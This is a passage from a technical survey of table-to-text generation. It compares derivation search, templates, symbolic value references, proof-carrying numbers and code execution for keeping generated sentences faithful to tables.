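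The result for the one-pass model is weaker evidence because that model, BART, a small text-to-text model, learned to write derivations from the same 221 examples. In *PLoG*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained similar models on far more data, about 427,000 synthetic derivations for one dataset and 800,000 for another. On tests for the two datasets, 92% and 93% of the derivations from the larger version of T5, another text-to-text model, executed to true, compared with 50% and 62% for BART. More than 90% of BART's errors were derivations that could not be parsed because of misspelt function names or mismatched brackets. A one-pass model can evidently do much better than BART did in MURMUR's comparison, and constraining BART's output with a grammar would prevent most of its errors.

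A wider search helped a little. On the validation set, raising the beam size from 10 to 20 took BLEU-3 from 10.3 to 10.7, and a beam of 100 reached 10.9. More training data for the value function had no clear effect on the sentences:

| Human-annotated derivations | Classifier accuracy | BLEU-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 221 | 76.2% | 10.8 |
| 443 | 78.5% | 10.6 |
| 1,085 | 80.3% | 10.9 |
| 7,145 | 82.8% | 10.7 |

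About half of the validation examples were correct, so 76% is well above guessing. Saha and colleagues conclude that around 200 derivations are enough to train a good value function. They may be right, but BLEU could also be too crude to detect an improvement in the system's choice of facts. Human ratings of how informative the sentences are would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Rejecting candidates that come out false

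Alonso and Agirre's system also writes a derivation with a trained model, but a grammar controls each step of the writing. At every point, the model can choose only among the kinds of element that may come next. It works in two passes. The first writes a sketch with the operations in place and the details blank:

`eq { avg { filter_str_eq { all_rows ; __ ; __ } ; __ } ; __ }`

The second fills in the columns and values. The model produces several candidates this way, and the system executes each one on the table. It discards those that return false and, from the rest, keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Alonso and Agirre call this False Candidate Rejection.

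On the development set, rejecting candidates that came out false raised the share of derivations that exactly matched the human-made one from 38.9% to 46.5%, but lowered the share with the right sketch from 58.5% to 56.0%. The drop can happen when the top candidate has the right operations but a wrong column. That candidate comes out false and is rejected, and the next true candidate may have a different structure.

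An example from American football shows why execution helps. The target sentence says that the Philadelphia Eagles' winning games in 1979 had an average attendance of 52,500. The printed table has four wins, with crowds of 67,000, 54,000, 27,500 and 61,500, which average 52,500. A candidate that leaves out the filter for wins averages all five games and gets 49,940. This doesn't match 52,500, so the system rejects the candidate.

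That check depends on the system already having the number 52,500. Alonso and Agirre took the values from the human-made derivations and gave them to the model as input. Of these values, 72.2% appeared in table cells, 20.8% were results of calculations, and 7.1% were other figures, such as thresholds for a comparison. The model matched 4.9% of the derivations without any of these values, and 42.7% when it had all of them but not the table. The task is therefore close to reconstructing the working from a given answer. The researchers chose this set-up to separate choosing content from writing derivations, and left automatic selection of values for later research.

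Exact matching also understates the quality of the derivations, since one that differs from the human-made version can be just as valid. Alonso and Agirre examined derivations that differed from the human-made version but led to sentences that people judged faithful to the table. In 69% of them, the structure was similar but a different column or value changed the meaning. In 15%, the meaning was the same as in the human version, and in 16%, both structure and meaning differed.

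Rejection becomes less reliable when the known value is a small number. Few calculations on the Eagles table would give 52,500 by accident, but many on the Roth table give 2. The number 2 is Roth's highest number of wins in a season, and it is also the number of rows for the 500cc class, for 1982, for 4 points and for 14 points. If a sentence says that Roth had two entries in the 500cc class, a spurious program that takes the maximum of the wins column also passes the test, so executing it can't expose the mistake.

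### Templates that cannot come out false

*LoFT* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) generates true derivations from 45 templates, without search and without training a model to write the derivations. Each template is a derivation with the columns, values and some function names left blank. The system picks a template at random, in proportion to its frequency in 15,637 training examples, and fills it in from the innermost operation outwards. For each table and set of selected columns, it generates 20 candidate derivations that execute to true.

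The method follows *PLoG*, where Liu and colleagues set out the rules for filling the blanks:

- A column is a random choice from the table's columns.
- The value in a filter is a random choice from a column of the table.
- In an `eq` test, the value on one side is the result that the other side has just produced.
- For a comparison, the program first works out how the two values are related and then chooses "greater", "less" or "equal" to fit.

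On the Roth table, a template for superlatives might become "the row with the most points", then "the team in that row". The program runs both steps, gets hb - honda and copies it into the blank. A trial can fail if a step can't run, such as one that averages team names, but every trial that finishes gives a true derivation.

Templates can also express claims that MURMUR's search cannot reach. One template looks up a value in each of two rows and compares them, which would cover the claim that Roth scored more points in 1989 than in 1988. MURMUR's search extends one result at a time, and it has no module for comparing two separately computed numbers.

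These rules do not test whether a derivation is worth reporting. The weighting keeps the mix of counts, averages and superlatives close to that in human writing, but the system chooses columns blindly, so it can report that the average year is 1984.6. *LoFT* relies on variety instead of a score. It writes a sentence for each candidate, drops those that a separate classifier judges false and returns five of the rest at random.

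The comparison with an earlier system, R2D2, shows that BLEU can disagree with human judgement. R2D2 learned to generate sentences and to detect unfaithful ones, without using derivations. It scored 18.6 on BLEU-3, against 14.9 for *LoFT*. But four expert annotators, who checked five sentences for each of 50 tables, judged 75.0% of *LoFT*'s sentences faithful and 71.5% of R2D2's. They also compared how much of each table the five sentences covered, for these two systems and a third. *LoFT* was best or joint best for 29 of the 50 tables, and R2D2 for 5. Zhao and colleagues attribute *LoFT*'s lower BLEU score to the fact that it often describes a different part of the table from the reference. *LoFT*'s lead in faithfulness is only 3.5 points, so its gain in coverage is the stronger result. Because every derivation behind *LoFT*'s sentences was true, the errors in the unfaithful quarter must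 come from the step that turns derivations into text.

Automatic measures of faithfulness can also disagree with human judgment. In the *PLoG* experiments, training on synthetic derivations raised the smaller T5 model's score on one such measure from 52.4% to 61.7% on LogicNLG, while its BLEU-3 score fell from 19.3 to 18.9. Human annotators found no improvement, judging 40.5% of its sentences correct before the training and 40.0% after. Their ratings of the larger T5 model and BART rose by 11 and 18 points, respectively.

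### Comparing a result with itself

*LoFT*'s templates copy the compared value from the computed result, so the final `eq` test can't fail, as with Roth's average of 103.6. The test passes whether the calculation is a sum of years or an average of points.

MURMUR's search has the same weakness. One of the outputs that Saha and colleagues print is for a table of five Latvian films submitted for an Academy Award, and it includes this derivation:

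`eq { count { all_rows } ; 5 }`

No cell in the table contains just the number 5, so the 5 almost certainly came from the count. In that case, the stopping rule, which requires a result of true, filters out nothing here. Any chain of modules that produces a number or a string can be closed with an `eq` that always returns true, so only the value function can keep the search from producing a useless sentence.

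The other derivations for that table show that the value function does not always avoid redundant or trivial results. One counts the rows again after applying `filter_all`, which changes nothing, so two of the five results state the same fact. Another applies `only` to the row for the film *Defenders of Riga* and confirms that there is exactly one such row, which would be true of every film in the table.

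A value from outside the derivation can expose an error, as Alonso and Agirre's 52,500 did with the missing filter. But a logical form doesn't record where its numbers came from, so an `eq` with an independent value looks the same as one with a copied value. A reader who sees "= true" can't tell from the logical form alone whether the system has checked anything.

Saha and colleagues illustrate their training data with a derivation that compares Roth's average points in winless rows with 29, but the points in those ten rows add up to 288, so the average is 28.8. Under the written definition of `eq`, the comparison should be false. The code presumably allows a small difference, but a reader who reruns the derivation from the published definitions gets a different answer.

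### Letting a language model propose the steps

Listing every option and scoring each one with a small classifier made sense when large models were poor at planning. *TabTracer* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a system that answers questions about tables, instead has a large language model propose the steps. The model sees the question and the current table, and suggests three actions at each point, whereas a full list for the Roth table would contain 505. Each action selects columns, filters rows or runs Python code that the model writes for the calculation.

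The program checks the proposals in order, rejecting those that name a missing column or repeat an action that has already failed, and runs the first one that passes. The language model then looks at the result and gives it a score, which the system scales to between 0 and 1. The score also updates the averages of all the earlier steps on that branch. To decide which branch to extend next, the system compares

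`average score + C × √( log(visits to parent + 1) / visits to this branch )`

The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and the constant C controls how strongly. For example, suppose C is 1 and the search has visited the parent six times. A branch with an average of 0.8 after five visits scores 1.42, while one with an average of 0.6 after a single visit scores 2.00, so the search returns to the less-visited branch. This method, called Monte Carlo tree search, lets the system abandon an early mistake because it saves every intermediate table and can go back to any of them.

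*TabTracer* also computes a fingerprint of each table's contents and discards any step that leaves the table unchanged. The same rule in MURMUR would have removed the redundant `filter_all` from the Latvian example.

On three table-reasoning benchmarks, Luo and colleagues report accuracy up to 6.7% higher than the best competing methods, with 59% to 84% fewer tokens. They also argue mathematically that the search converges on the best sequence of steps, assuming that the model's scores are consistent and that exploration continues indefinitely. The experiments allowed only 15 attempts per question, so the benchmark results are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

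This change makes the search harder to check. The saved tables make each filter easy to rerun, but a model's judgment determines which branch the system follows and when it stops. *TabTracer* stops when the language model reports that it has found a solution or when its attempts run out, whereas MURMUR stops when a module returns true, which may prove little but is reproducible.

It may not be possible to score partial derivations at all. *Deep Tabular Research via Continual Experience-Driven Execution* (2026) argues that in long table analyses, credit for a good result cannot be divided among the individual operations. Its system composes whole sequences of operations, scores each sequence by its expected usefulness, and revises these estimates using the results of execution. In the Roth table, for example, keeping the winless rows is sensible if the next step averages points but pointless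 if it averages wins, so no score for the filter alone can be right in both cases.

*Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) also compares complete attempts. A model works through the same question several times, and the system picks the attempt with the highest reward. A fixed formula calculates the reward from the tables produced in each attempt. The formula is based on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap similar to BLEU. Anyone can recompute the score to confirm why the system chose an attempt, which is not possible with a language model's rating. But if the model misreads the question every time, the system will still select one of the misreadings.

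## Turning a derivation into a sentence

MURMUR's search ends with a derivation, but most readers want a sentence, so a language model writes one from the derivation. This step is called surface realization.

### What the model gets to see

Saha and colleagues prompt OPT-175B with an instruction, one solved example and the new case. Each case gives the table's topic, its column headings and the logical form. In the solved example, from the 1938 US Open golf tournament, `most_greater_eq { all_rows ; to par ; 9 }` becomes the statement that the majority of players scored "at least 9 over par or above". For Roth's average with hb - honda, the new case would give the topic "Reinhold Roth", the headings year, class, team, points and wins, and the logical form shown earlier.

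Saha and colleagues deliberately leave the table's rows out of the module's input, although the module's formal definition includes the whole table. They observed that including the rows made the model more prone to hallucinate, or state things the data does not support. They suggest that a model with the full table may not limit itself to the facts in the derivation, but they give no figures comparing results with and without the rows.

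Leaving out the rows also means that the model has to guess what a row stands for, even though it has every value it needs for the sentence. Neither the topic nor the headings show that Roth raced motorcycles, or that the points in each row are for a season and not a single race, so the model could easily write "103.6 points per race" by mistake. By contrast, *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (2025) includes both the full table and the logical form in its prompt for this task, and Alonso and Agirre also give their model both.

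### MURMUR's sentences about tables

Two experts judged 40 sentences from direct prompting and 40 from MURMUR, covering eight tables. These are the averages of their two sets of judgments:

| Judgment | Direct prompting | MURMUR |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.7% | 55.0% |
| Partly correct | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Incorrect | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Ungrammatical | 12.5% | 5.0% |

The share of fully correct sentences nearly doubled, but the share of incorrect ones stayed at 38.8%. The whole gain came from fewer partly correct and ungrammatical sentences. The exact tie is partly luck, because the experts disagreed about direct prompting. The spread that Saha and colleagues report implies that one expert found 12 incorrect sentences there and the other 19. For MURMUR, the counts were 14 and 17.

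All of MURMUR's derivations returned true on their tables, so most of its incorrect sentences probably misreport a correct derivation. A few could come from loosely defined modules, such as an `arg_min` that picks one of several tied rows. Saha and colleagues do not break these errors down by cause.

MURMUR's correct sentences were also more likely to involve a computation, such as a count or a sum. About 95% of them did, compared with 62% for direct prompting, whose other correct sentences only restated table cells. Out of 40 sentences from each method, about 21 from MURMUR and 7 from direct prompting correctly stated a computed fact.

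The experts did not rate chain-of-thought prompting, so BLEU is the only basis for comparing it with MURMUR. MURMUR scored 11.2 on BLEU-3 and chain-of-thought scored 8.8. On single words, MURMUR scored 39.8, direct prompting 37.2 and chain-of-thought 35.6. Models fine-tuned on 37,000 pairs of tables and sentences scored up to 15.3 on BLEU-3, but they had learned from the same kind of sentences that BLEU uses as references.

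### Writing first and merging afterwards

MURMUR's graph version reverses the order, writing a sentence for each fact and then merging the sentences. An error in an early sentence can therefore carry over into any text built from it.

Saha and colleagues tested this version on WebNLG, a dataset of small graphs paired with descriptions. METEOR, the second measure in the table below, also compares words with a reference but counts synonyms as matches.

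| System | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, one solved example | 33.6 | 30.8 |
| Direct prompting, five solved examples | 39.5 | 34.4 |
| Chain-of-thought, one solved example | 18.0 | 22.6 |
| MURMUR, one solved example | 41.3 | 37.1 |
| T5-large, fine-tuned on 7,000 examples | 59.9 | 44.0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting did much worse than asking for the description directly. Saha and colleagues attribute this to weak links between the intermediate sentences, which the model writes in one go. MURMUR's advantage over direct prompting shrinks from 7.7 BLEU points to 1.8 when direct prompting gets five examples, so the modules help partly by demonstrating the task more clearly.

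Two experts also counted errors in the descriptions of 50 graphs, which had 3.8 facts on average. Direct prompting left out 1.64 facts per description, and MURMUR left out 0.73. MURMUR also reduced unsupported statements from 0.77 to 0.43 per description, but it increased grammar and style problems from 0.14 to 0.30, because merging sentences two at a time produces awkward prose. For example, it described Houston as the largest city in Texas "where Austin, Texas is part of Texas".

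The individual steps were less reliable than one might expect from the BLEU scores. In six graphs, the experts judged 82% of the 28 first-stage sentences and 64% of the 22 mergers correct. If errors were independent, a graph with four facts, which needs four sentences and three mergers, would be error-free only about 12% of the time. In one example, the data gives only the date on which the American politician Alvah Sabin's career ended, and MURMUR wrote that "he played from 1857-03-03 to 1857-03-03". In another, the data lists an airport's runway length as 600.0 with no unit, and the model added "metres", a sensible guess that the data does not confirm.

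### Where the errors come from

A false sentence about a table can result from a poor choice of facts, a wrong derivation or bad wording. Alonso and Agirre separated these causes by giving GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, progressively more help. Eighteen volunteers judged sentences for 90 tables as true, false or nonsense. Two volunteers judged each sentence, and the researchers dropped any sentence on which the two disagreed.

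| What GPT-2 received along with the table | Faithful | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.2% | 16.8 |
| An automatic logical form, built without selected values | not rated | 15.6 |
| Selected values | 44.9% | 26.8 |
| An automatic logical form, built from selected values | 75.0% | 27.2 |
| A human-made logical form | 82.4% | 31.7 |

The 20.2% comes from the original Logic2Text study by Chen and colleagues. Alonso and Agirre consider it roughly comparable because their own result for human-made logical forms matched that study's.

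Knowing which values to write about added about 25 points, and turning those values into a logical form added another 30. Human-made logical forms added 7 more, but that difference could easily be chance, because the percentages fit samples of only 64 and 74 sentences after the researchers removed the disagreements. The 30-point gain is too large to be chance.

The system that scored 75.0% used selected values from the human-made logical forms, so it was not fully automatic. Without those values, automatic logical forms did not clearly improve BLEU. The human ratings therefore show that a logical form helps a model state a chosen fact correctly, but not that a system can choose the fact.

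BLEU barely reflected the main effect, rising by 0.4 points while faithfulness rose by 30. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in newer models. Adapting them to the task brought their sentences closer to the references without necessarily reducing factual errors.

Even with a human-made logical form, 17.6% of the sentences were false or nonsensical. Alonso and Agirre sorted a sample of these failures into three groups, illustrated here with the Roth table:

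- In 40%, the sentence got a comparison wrong. It might say that Roth scored fewer points in 1989 than in 1988, when the logical form has "greater". Others dropped a qualifier, so that a claim about most of his entries became a claim about all of them.
- In 33%, the sentence left out a branch of the logical form. Dropping the filter for hb - honda would give "Roth averaged 103.6 points", which is false for the whole table.
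- In 27%, the wording or spelling was wrong. In a real example, "francisco" became "foulisco".

These percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 sentences (six, five and four), so they are rough. Alonso and Agirre suggest that GPT-2 may have been too small to distinguish similar comparisons, and that its training data had few examples of each kind. Only 44% of the logical forms in that data contained any of the 22 comparison functions. They also note that models working without logical forms make the same mistakes.

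### Stronger models without a derivation

OPT-175B and GPT-2 are both long obsolete. A better model would make fewer of these errors, and might write true sentences straight from the table, without a derivation. In *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had people rate whether sentences about LogicNLG tables were supported. With two solved examples, 89% of GPT-4's sentences were supported under direct prompting and 92% under chain-of-thought prompting. With no examples, 90% were supported. *LoFT*, which writes from true derivations but uses a much smaller model, scored 81% in the same evaluation, and Llama 2 with chain-of-thought prompting scored 83%.

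So by 2023, a strong model reading the table directly was more faithful than a weak one writing from a correct derivation. Zhao and colleagues did not give GPT-4 any derivations, so their results don't show how much it would have gained from them. The three-point difference between GPT-4's two prompting methods is also too small to be much evidence about written reasoning.

The LogicNLG tables had been public since 2020, and GPT-4 may have seen them in training. Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025), in *FreshTab*, avoided this problem by collecting Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025, after the models' training data ended. They gave four open models chain-of-thought prompts and hired crowd workers to mark errors in 250 sentences per model from each set of tables. Here are the numbers of "incorrect" and "misleading" marks per 100 sentences:

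| Model | Older LogicNLG tables | New tables, similar topics | New tables, even mix of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 27 | 30 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled to 70B | 36 | 24 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 34 | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43 | 36 | 38 |

These error rates are much higher than GPT-4's, but the two studies defined errors differently. The crowd workers highlighted individual words and could mark a true statement as misleading, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked for a single verdict per sentence. Comparing the columns is safer. The models made fewer errors on new tables than on ones they might have memorized, the opposite of what one would expect if memorization had helped.

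Onderková and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the models writing safer sentences. On the older tables, the models wrote claims such as "3 episodes have ratings above 16%", which require counting. On the new ones, they more often restated a single cell, as in "France is in qualifying group D". A low error rate under free-form prompting can therefore mean that a model is making simpler claims, as in the OPT-175B sentences that MURMUR's evaluators judged correct. Some errors came from misreading the table as a whole. One sentence said that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival, but the table listed only that film's awards.

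The more recent *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) keeps the difficulty steadier by asking models for one kind of statement. Each model wrote 20 claims per table using words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". The paper defines "most" as more than half, which settles the ambiguity in MURMUR's `most_eq`. To judge a claim, a reader has to find the group it refers to, count its members and count how many fit the description. Human annotators checked 600 claims per model, drawn from 30 tables.

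| Model | Claims judged true |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.5% |

The GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI released in 2025, reason at length before answering, and the Llama models do not. The two families also differ in age and training, so Eida and colleagues don't attribute the difference in results to reasoning alone. The tables, which GPT-5.5 generated, were easy in some respects, because they had 15 complete rows and no stray text in the numeric columns, while real tables are often larger and messier. All four models are well behind today's best, which would probably make even fewer errors.

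Without derivations, 96.5% of the claims were already true, so derivations could improve accuracy only slightly on tables like these. But 21 of the 600 claims were false, and derivations could help readers find them, since the text alone does not show which ones they are.

### Inserting values instead of retyping them

A language model can miscopy a number from its prompt. To prevent this, the model can write a placeholder for ordinary code to fill in. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, call their version symbolically grounded generation, or SymGen. The model receives data as a list of named fields and writes a response that mixes words with field names. A parser then replaces each name with its value and keeps the link between the value and its field, so a reader who points at a number can see where it came from.

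If each result in Roth's derivation were a named field, the model would write:

`Reinhold Roth averaged {avg_points} points a season with {team}.`

The parser would insert 103.6 and hb - honda. The model never generates either value, so it cannot turn 103.6 into 106.3 or misspell the team's name.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tried two ways to get this output. In the direct method, the model writes the placeholders as it goes. In the indirect method, it first writes ordinary prose and then rewrites it with placeholders, which takes about twice as many tokens. They tested the direct method on 20 summaries of basketball games, where the same number often appears in many fields. Three of the researchers judged that 99.8% of GPT-3.5's placeholders and 99.5% of GPT-4's pointed to the right field. A program that searched the data for each number after the text was written found the right field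 only 35% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 46% for GPT-4.

The method can make answers worse, especially with weaker models. On 32 questions about company finances with no solved examples, judges accepted 93.75% of GPT-3.5's ordinary answers but only 65.63% of its answers with placeholders. For GPT-4, acceptance fell from 93.75% to 87.5% (two fewer answers) with the direct method and to 90.63% (one fewer) with the indirect one. Placeholders can also fail to match any field. In tests on biographies and basketball reports, up to 4% of outputs contained at least one placeholder the parser could not fill.

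A placeholder can hold a calculation as well as a field name. For example, the model can write an expression that adds a team's first two quarter scores, and the parser computes the half-time score. On 200 word problems with very large numbers, GPT-4 answered 75.0% correctly this way, compared with 64.0% using chain-of-thought and 79.5% using the Python programs of Gao and colleagues. The placeholder language has fewer features than Python, and many of the failures were reasonable but incorrect attempts to express the problem in it.

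References also speed up checking. In a study with 60 people, some summaries contained a number from the wrong field. Participants who could see the references took 20% less time on average to decide whether a summary was correct, but they were no better at spotting the errors.

References also do not prevent errors in the words around a value. "Roth averaged {avg_points} points over his career" renders without error but is false. Judging by Alonso and Agirre's sample, the method could prevent at most the 27% of errors that came from wording and spelling, because reversed comparisons and missing filters involve no copied value. Preventing all of them would raise their best result from 82.4% to about 87%. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied* (2026), which evaluates chart descriptions by GPT-5.4 and other models, similarly warns that a number can pass its check even if the sentence attaches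 it to the wrong category or misinterprets it.

### Checking the number as it appears

Inserted values can also look odd. Roth's average over all twelve rows is 48.8333..., and a parser that copies the stored value will print every digit unless the placeholder includes a rounding instruction. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, lets the model type the number itself and checks it before the reader sees it. The model wraps each number in a tag with an identifier. The identifier refers to a stored record, which Solatorio calls a claim, containing an indicator, a country, a year, a value and a unit. The program that displays the answer looks up the record and compares the two values under one of four rules:

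- The exact rule requires the typed value to equal the stored one.
- The rounding rule requires both values to be equal after rounding to a set number of decimal places.
- The alias rule allows different scales, such as 3 thousand for 3,000.
- The tolerance rule allows a set margin if the text includes a word such as "about".

Each number that passes the check gets a visible verification mark. Numbers that fail or have no tag remain unverified. Only the display program can add the mark, so the model cannot fake it by typing a tick.

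In Solatorio's demonstration, the World Bank's database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the program attached a warning under the exact rule. Most readers would consider 5.69 correct, so the rounding rule is more practical. But the rounding rule's published definition is too loose. When rounding to whole numbers, it accepts any typed value that rounds to the same whole number as the stored one, so 6.4% would pass against a true figure of 5.7%. Comparing the typed number with the rounded stored value would fix this.

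Solatorio proves that every number marked as verified matches some stored record under the chosen rule. The proof is short because the program marks a number only when it finds such a match. The proof doesn't guarantee that the record is the right one for the claim. A model could write that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7%, tag the number with the record for the Philippines and still receive the mark. A reader would have to open the record to see the mistake.

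The share of a typical answer that would carry the mark depends on how reliably models add the tags. Solatorio gives no measurements, reporting only that early experiments suggest they do so "with reasonable recall". The protocol also covers only values that are already in a source. Solatorio leaves averages and other derived values to future work, and proposes verifying them by running fixed functions on stored values. A derivation made of symbolic modules already works this way, so the 103.6 from Roth's `avg` step could serve as a record like any other.

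### Letting rules write the sentence

To rule out reversed comparisons and missing filters, a system has to control the words as well as the values. Hand-written templates did this long before language models, but they took a lot of work and often produced stilted text. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), language-model agents do that work in advance. They write a rule-based program that turns facts into sentences, and the program then runs without a language model. Six experts compared its output on 100 WebNLG graphs with that of a prompted Llama 3.3:

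| Problem found by the experts | Prompted Llama 3.3 | Rules written by GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Major hallucination | 5% | 0% |
| Minor hallucination, such as a misspelt name | 7% | 0% |
| Missing information | 6% | 6% |
| Ungrammatical or hard to read | 22% | 19% |

No hallucinations were found in 100 outputs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The sentences the rules produce read no worse than the model's own prose, so the usual objection to templates doesn't apply. Because the program is ordinary code, someone who finds a bad rule can correct it for every future sentence.

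WebNLG graphs contain facts to restate and nothing to calculate, so this result does not directly carry over to logical forms. MURMUR's 29 functions are few enough to write rules for, and a rule for `filter_eq` would always mention the filter. But the rule for `avg` would still need the information that each of Roth's hb - honda rows is a season.

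## Programs written by the model, and what execution adds to reasoning in prose

A list of functions as short as MURMUR's leaves out many ordinary questions. Suppose a reader wants to know how many more points a season Roth averaged with hb - honda than with yamaha. MURMUR cannot subtract one average from another, but a language model that writes Python needs only one line:

`t[t.team == "hb - honda"].points.mean() - t[t.team == "yamaha"].points.mean()`

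The yamaha rows average 6.25 points, so the interpreter returns 97.35.

In program-of-thought prompting, the model writes the whole program in one pass and an interpreter runs it once. The model chooses the operations, their order and their inputs as it writes, without search or a value function. No module grammar guarantees that the steps fit together, and nothing requires the program to compute its answer.

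### Programs that compute nothing

*Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) examined the programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote under program-of-thought prompting. The 30 sets of problems included logic puzzles, mathematics and questions about images. On the tasks best suited to a program, more than half of the outputs simply contained the final answer as a constant. In addition, 11.5% returned the wrong type of value and 6.3% had syntax errors.

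One question asked how many large objects in a picture were in front of a cyan object and behind a brown ball. The program set two counts to zero, followed by comments that reasoned about the picture. It then reset the counts to 2 and 1 and returned their sum, 3, but the right answer was 1. For Roth's average, the equivalent would be the program `answer = 103.6`. It would run without error and return the same number every time, but rerunning it would check nothing because the interpreter does no arithmetic.

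Stein and colleagues' own system, Per-Instance Program Synthesis (PIPS), writes a new program for each question and adds some of the missing structure:

1. The model rates its chances on ten criteria, such as how easily it could formalize the problem. The system uses these ratings to choose between a program and a chain of thought.
2. If it chooses a program, the model first turns the question into structured data, c(x), and then writes a program P that takes this data as its input. The answer is P(c(x)).
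3. An interpreter and a language model look for hard-coded answers, wrong types, syntax errors and unfinished code. If they find any, the model revises the program or the data, up to a set number of times.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, PIPS produced 75.6% fewer hard-coded answers and 49.2% fewer wrong types than program-of-thought on the algorithmic questions. The table below shows how much accuracy rose when PIPS repaired each kind of fault on the Big Bench Extra Hard puzzles, which make up 23 of the 30 sets.

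| Fault repaired | Samples | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 200 | 20.0 points |
| Wrong type returned | 297 | 16.8 points |
| Unfinished code | 194 | 7.2 points |
| Hard-coded answer | 1,138 | 5.2 points |

Hard-coded answers were by far the most common fault, but repairing them improved accuracy the least, presumably because the model had often reached the right answer without the program. This repair is still the most useful of the four for anyone who needs to check the answer, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure.

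Over all 30 sets, PIPS beat program-of-thought by 8.6 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5.7 with o4-mini and 0.8 with GPT-4.1-mini. These are differences in harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the hardest tasks (scores of 10% and 90% have a harmonic mean of 18%). Giving the program explicit data made the largest difference, raising the score of a single attempt on the Big Bench puzzles from 4.3 to 12.9. Rounds of revision raised it to 18.3, and choosing between program and prose raised it to 20.8.

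A language model still extracts the data, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees it does so faithfully. If the model left out Roth's 1986 season while copying the table, even a correct program would return an average of 127 instead of 103.6.

### Running code between steps

A one-pass program commits to a plan before the model has seen any results. Later systems let the model write some code, read the output and then decide what to do next. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, write the resulting record as

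`(q, t₁, c₁, o₁, t₂, c₂, o₂, …, a)`

where q is the question, each t is a passage of prose, each c is a block of code, each o is its output and a is the answer.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex extend this loop to long tasks. Fu and colleagues call the software around the model a harness. The harness supplies tools, memory, an isolated place to run code, and limits on what the code may do. Within the harness, a model can also write tests and temporary tools for its own use.

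When a model alternates between prose and code, the record resembles a derivation, but the prose can contain values that no interpreter has computed. Suppose the model adds up Roth's points in prose, gets 508 instead of 518, and then runs `508 / 5`. The interpreter correctly returns 101.6, and the mistake is now harder to see. Hwang and colleagues list this as one of three common faults. The other two are solving the whole problem in prose and running code only to confirm the answer, and describing an algorithm in full and then repeating it as code.

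Their remedy, THINC, allows prose only once, for a short plan. The model then writes a series of code blocks, each building on the earlier outputs. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, first on 12,200 examples in this format and then with reinforcement learning. In the trained model, 99.2% of final answers came from the interpreter's output. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics problems.

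| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prose only | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to use Python | 62.6% |
| ASTER-4B, trained to alternate prose and code | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, prose only | 75.2% |
| THINC-4B | 78.1% |

Giving Qwen3-4B an interpreter without training it to use one did not help; its score fell by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The gain from 65.0% to 78.1% reflects extra training as well as code. ASTER-4B is a fairer comparison because it started from the same model and had similar training. THINC leads it by about four points, but each score has a 95% interval of more than four points either way, so the advantage of code over a mixture of prose and code is uncertain.

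*TableMind++* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to work on tables in a similar loop of planning, running code and reflecting on the output. The system also compares each new plan with a memory of past successes and failures, and rewrites code when the model assigned low probabilities to the code's tokens.

### The same program, simulated and executed

A comparison of chain-of-thought with program-of-thought changes two things at once. The model writes code instead of prose, and an interpreter works out the result instead of the model. To separate the two, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, had each model attempt every problem by three routes:

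- **Prose:** the model reasons in ordinary language, and the prompt forbids code.
- **Simulation:** the model writes a Python program, then works through it in text to reach an answer.
- **Execution:** a Python interpreter runs the program from the simulation route.

The 40 tasks comprised 1,113 problem instances and included arithmetic, sorting, string matching, graph problems and NP-hard optimization (problems with no known efficient general method). Six models attempted each instance three times: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral. The table groups the tasks by how quickly the work grows with input size.

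| Tasks | Instances | Prose | Simulation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-time arithmetic (3 tasks) | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Binary search (1) | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Linear time (4) | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Quadratic time (16) | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| NP-hard optimization (6) | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Ten other tasks | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All 40 tasks** | **1,113** | **17.21%** | **17.37%** | **48.84%** |

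Writing code without running it made no measurable difference compared with reasoning in prose. The gap between prose and simulation was 0.15 points (95% interval −0.30 to 0.61). Running the code added 31.47 points over simulation (interval 29.20 to 33.71). Simulation and execution use the same program, so this gain cannot come from the notation.

Tong and colleagues break the gap down as

`P(C) × e − P(not C) × r`

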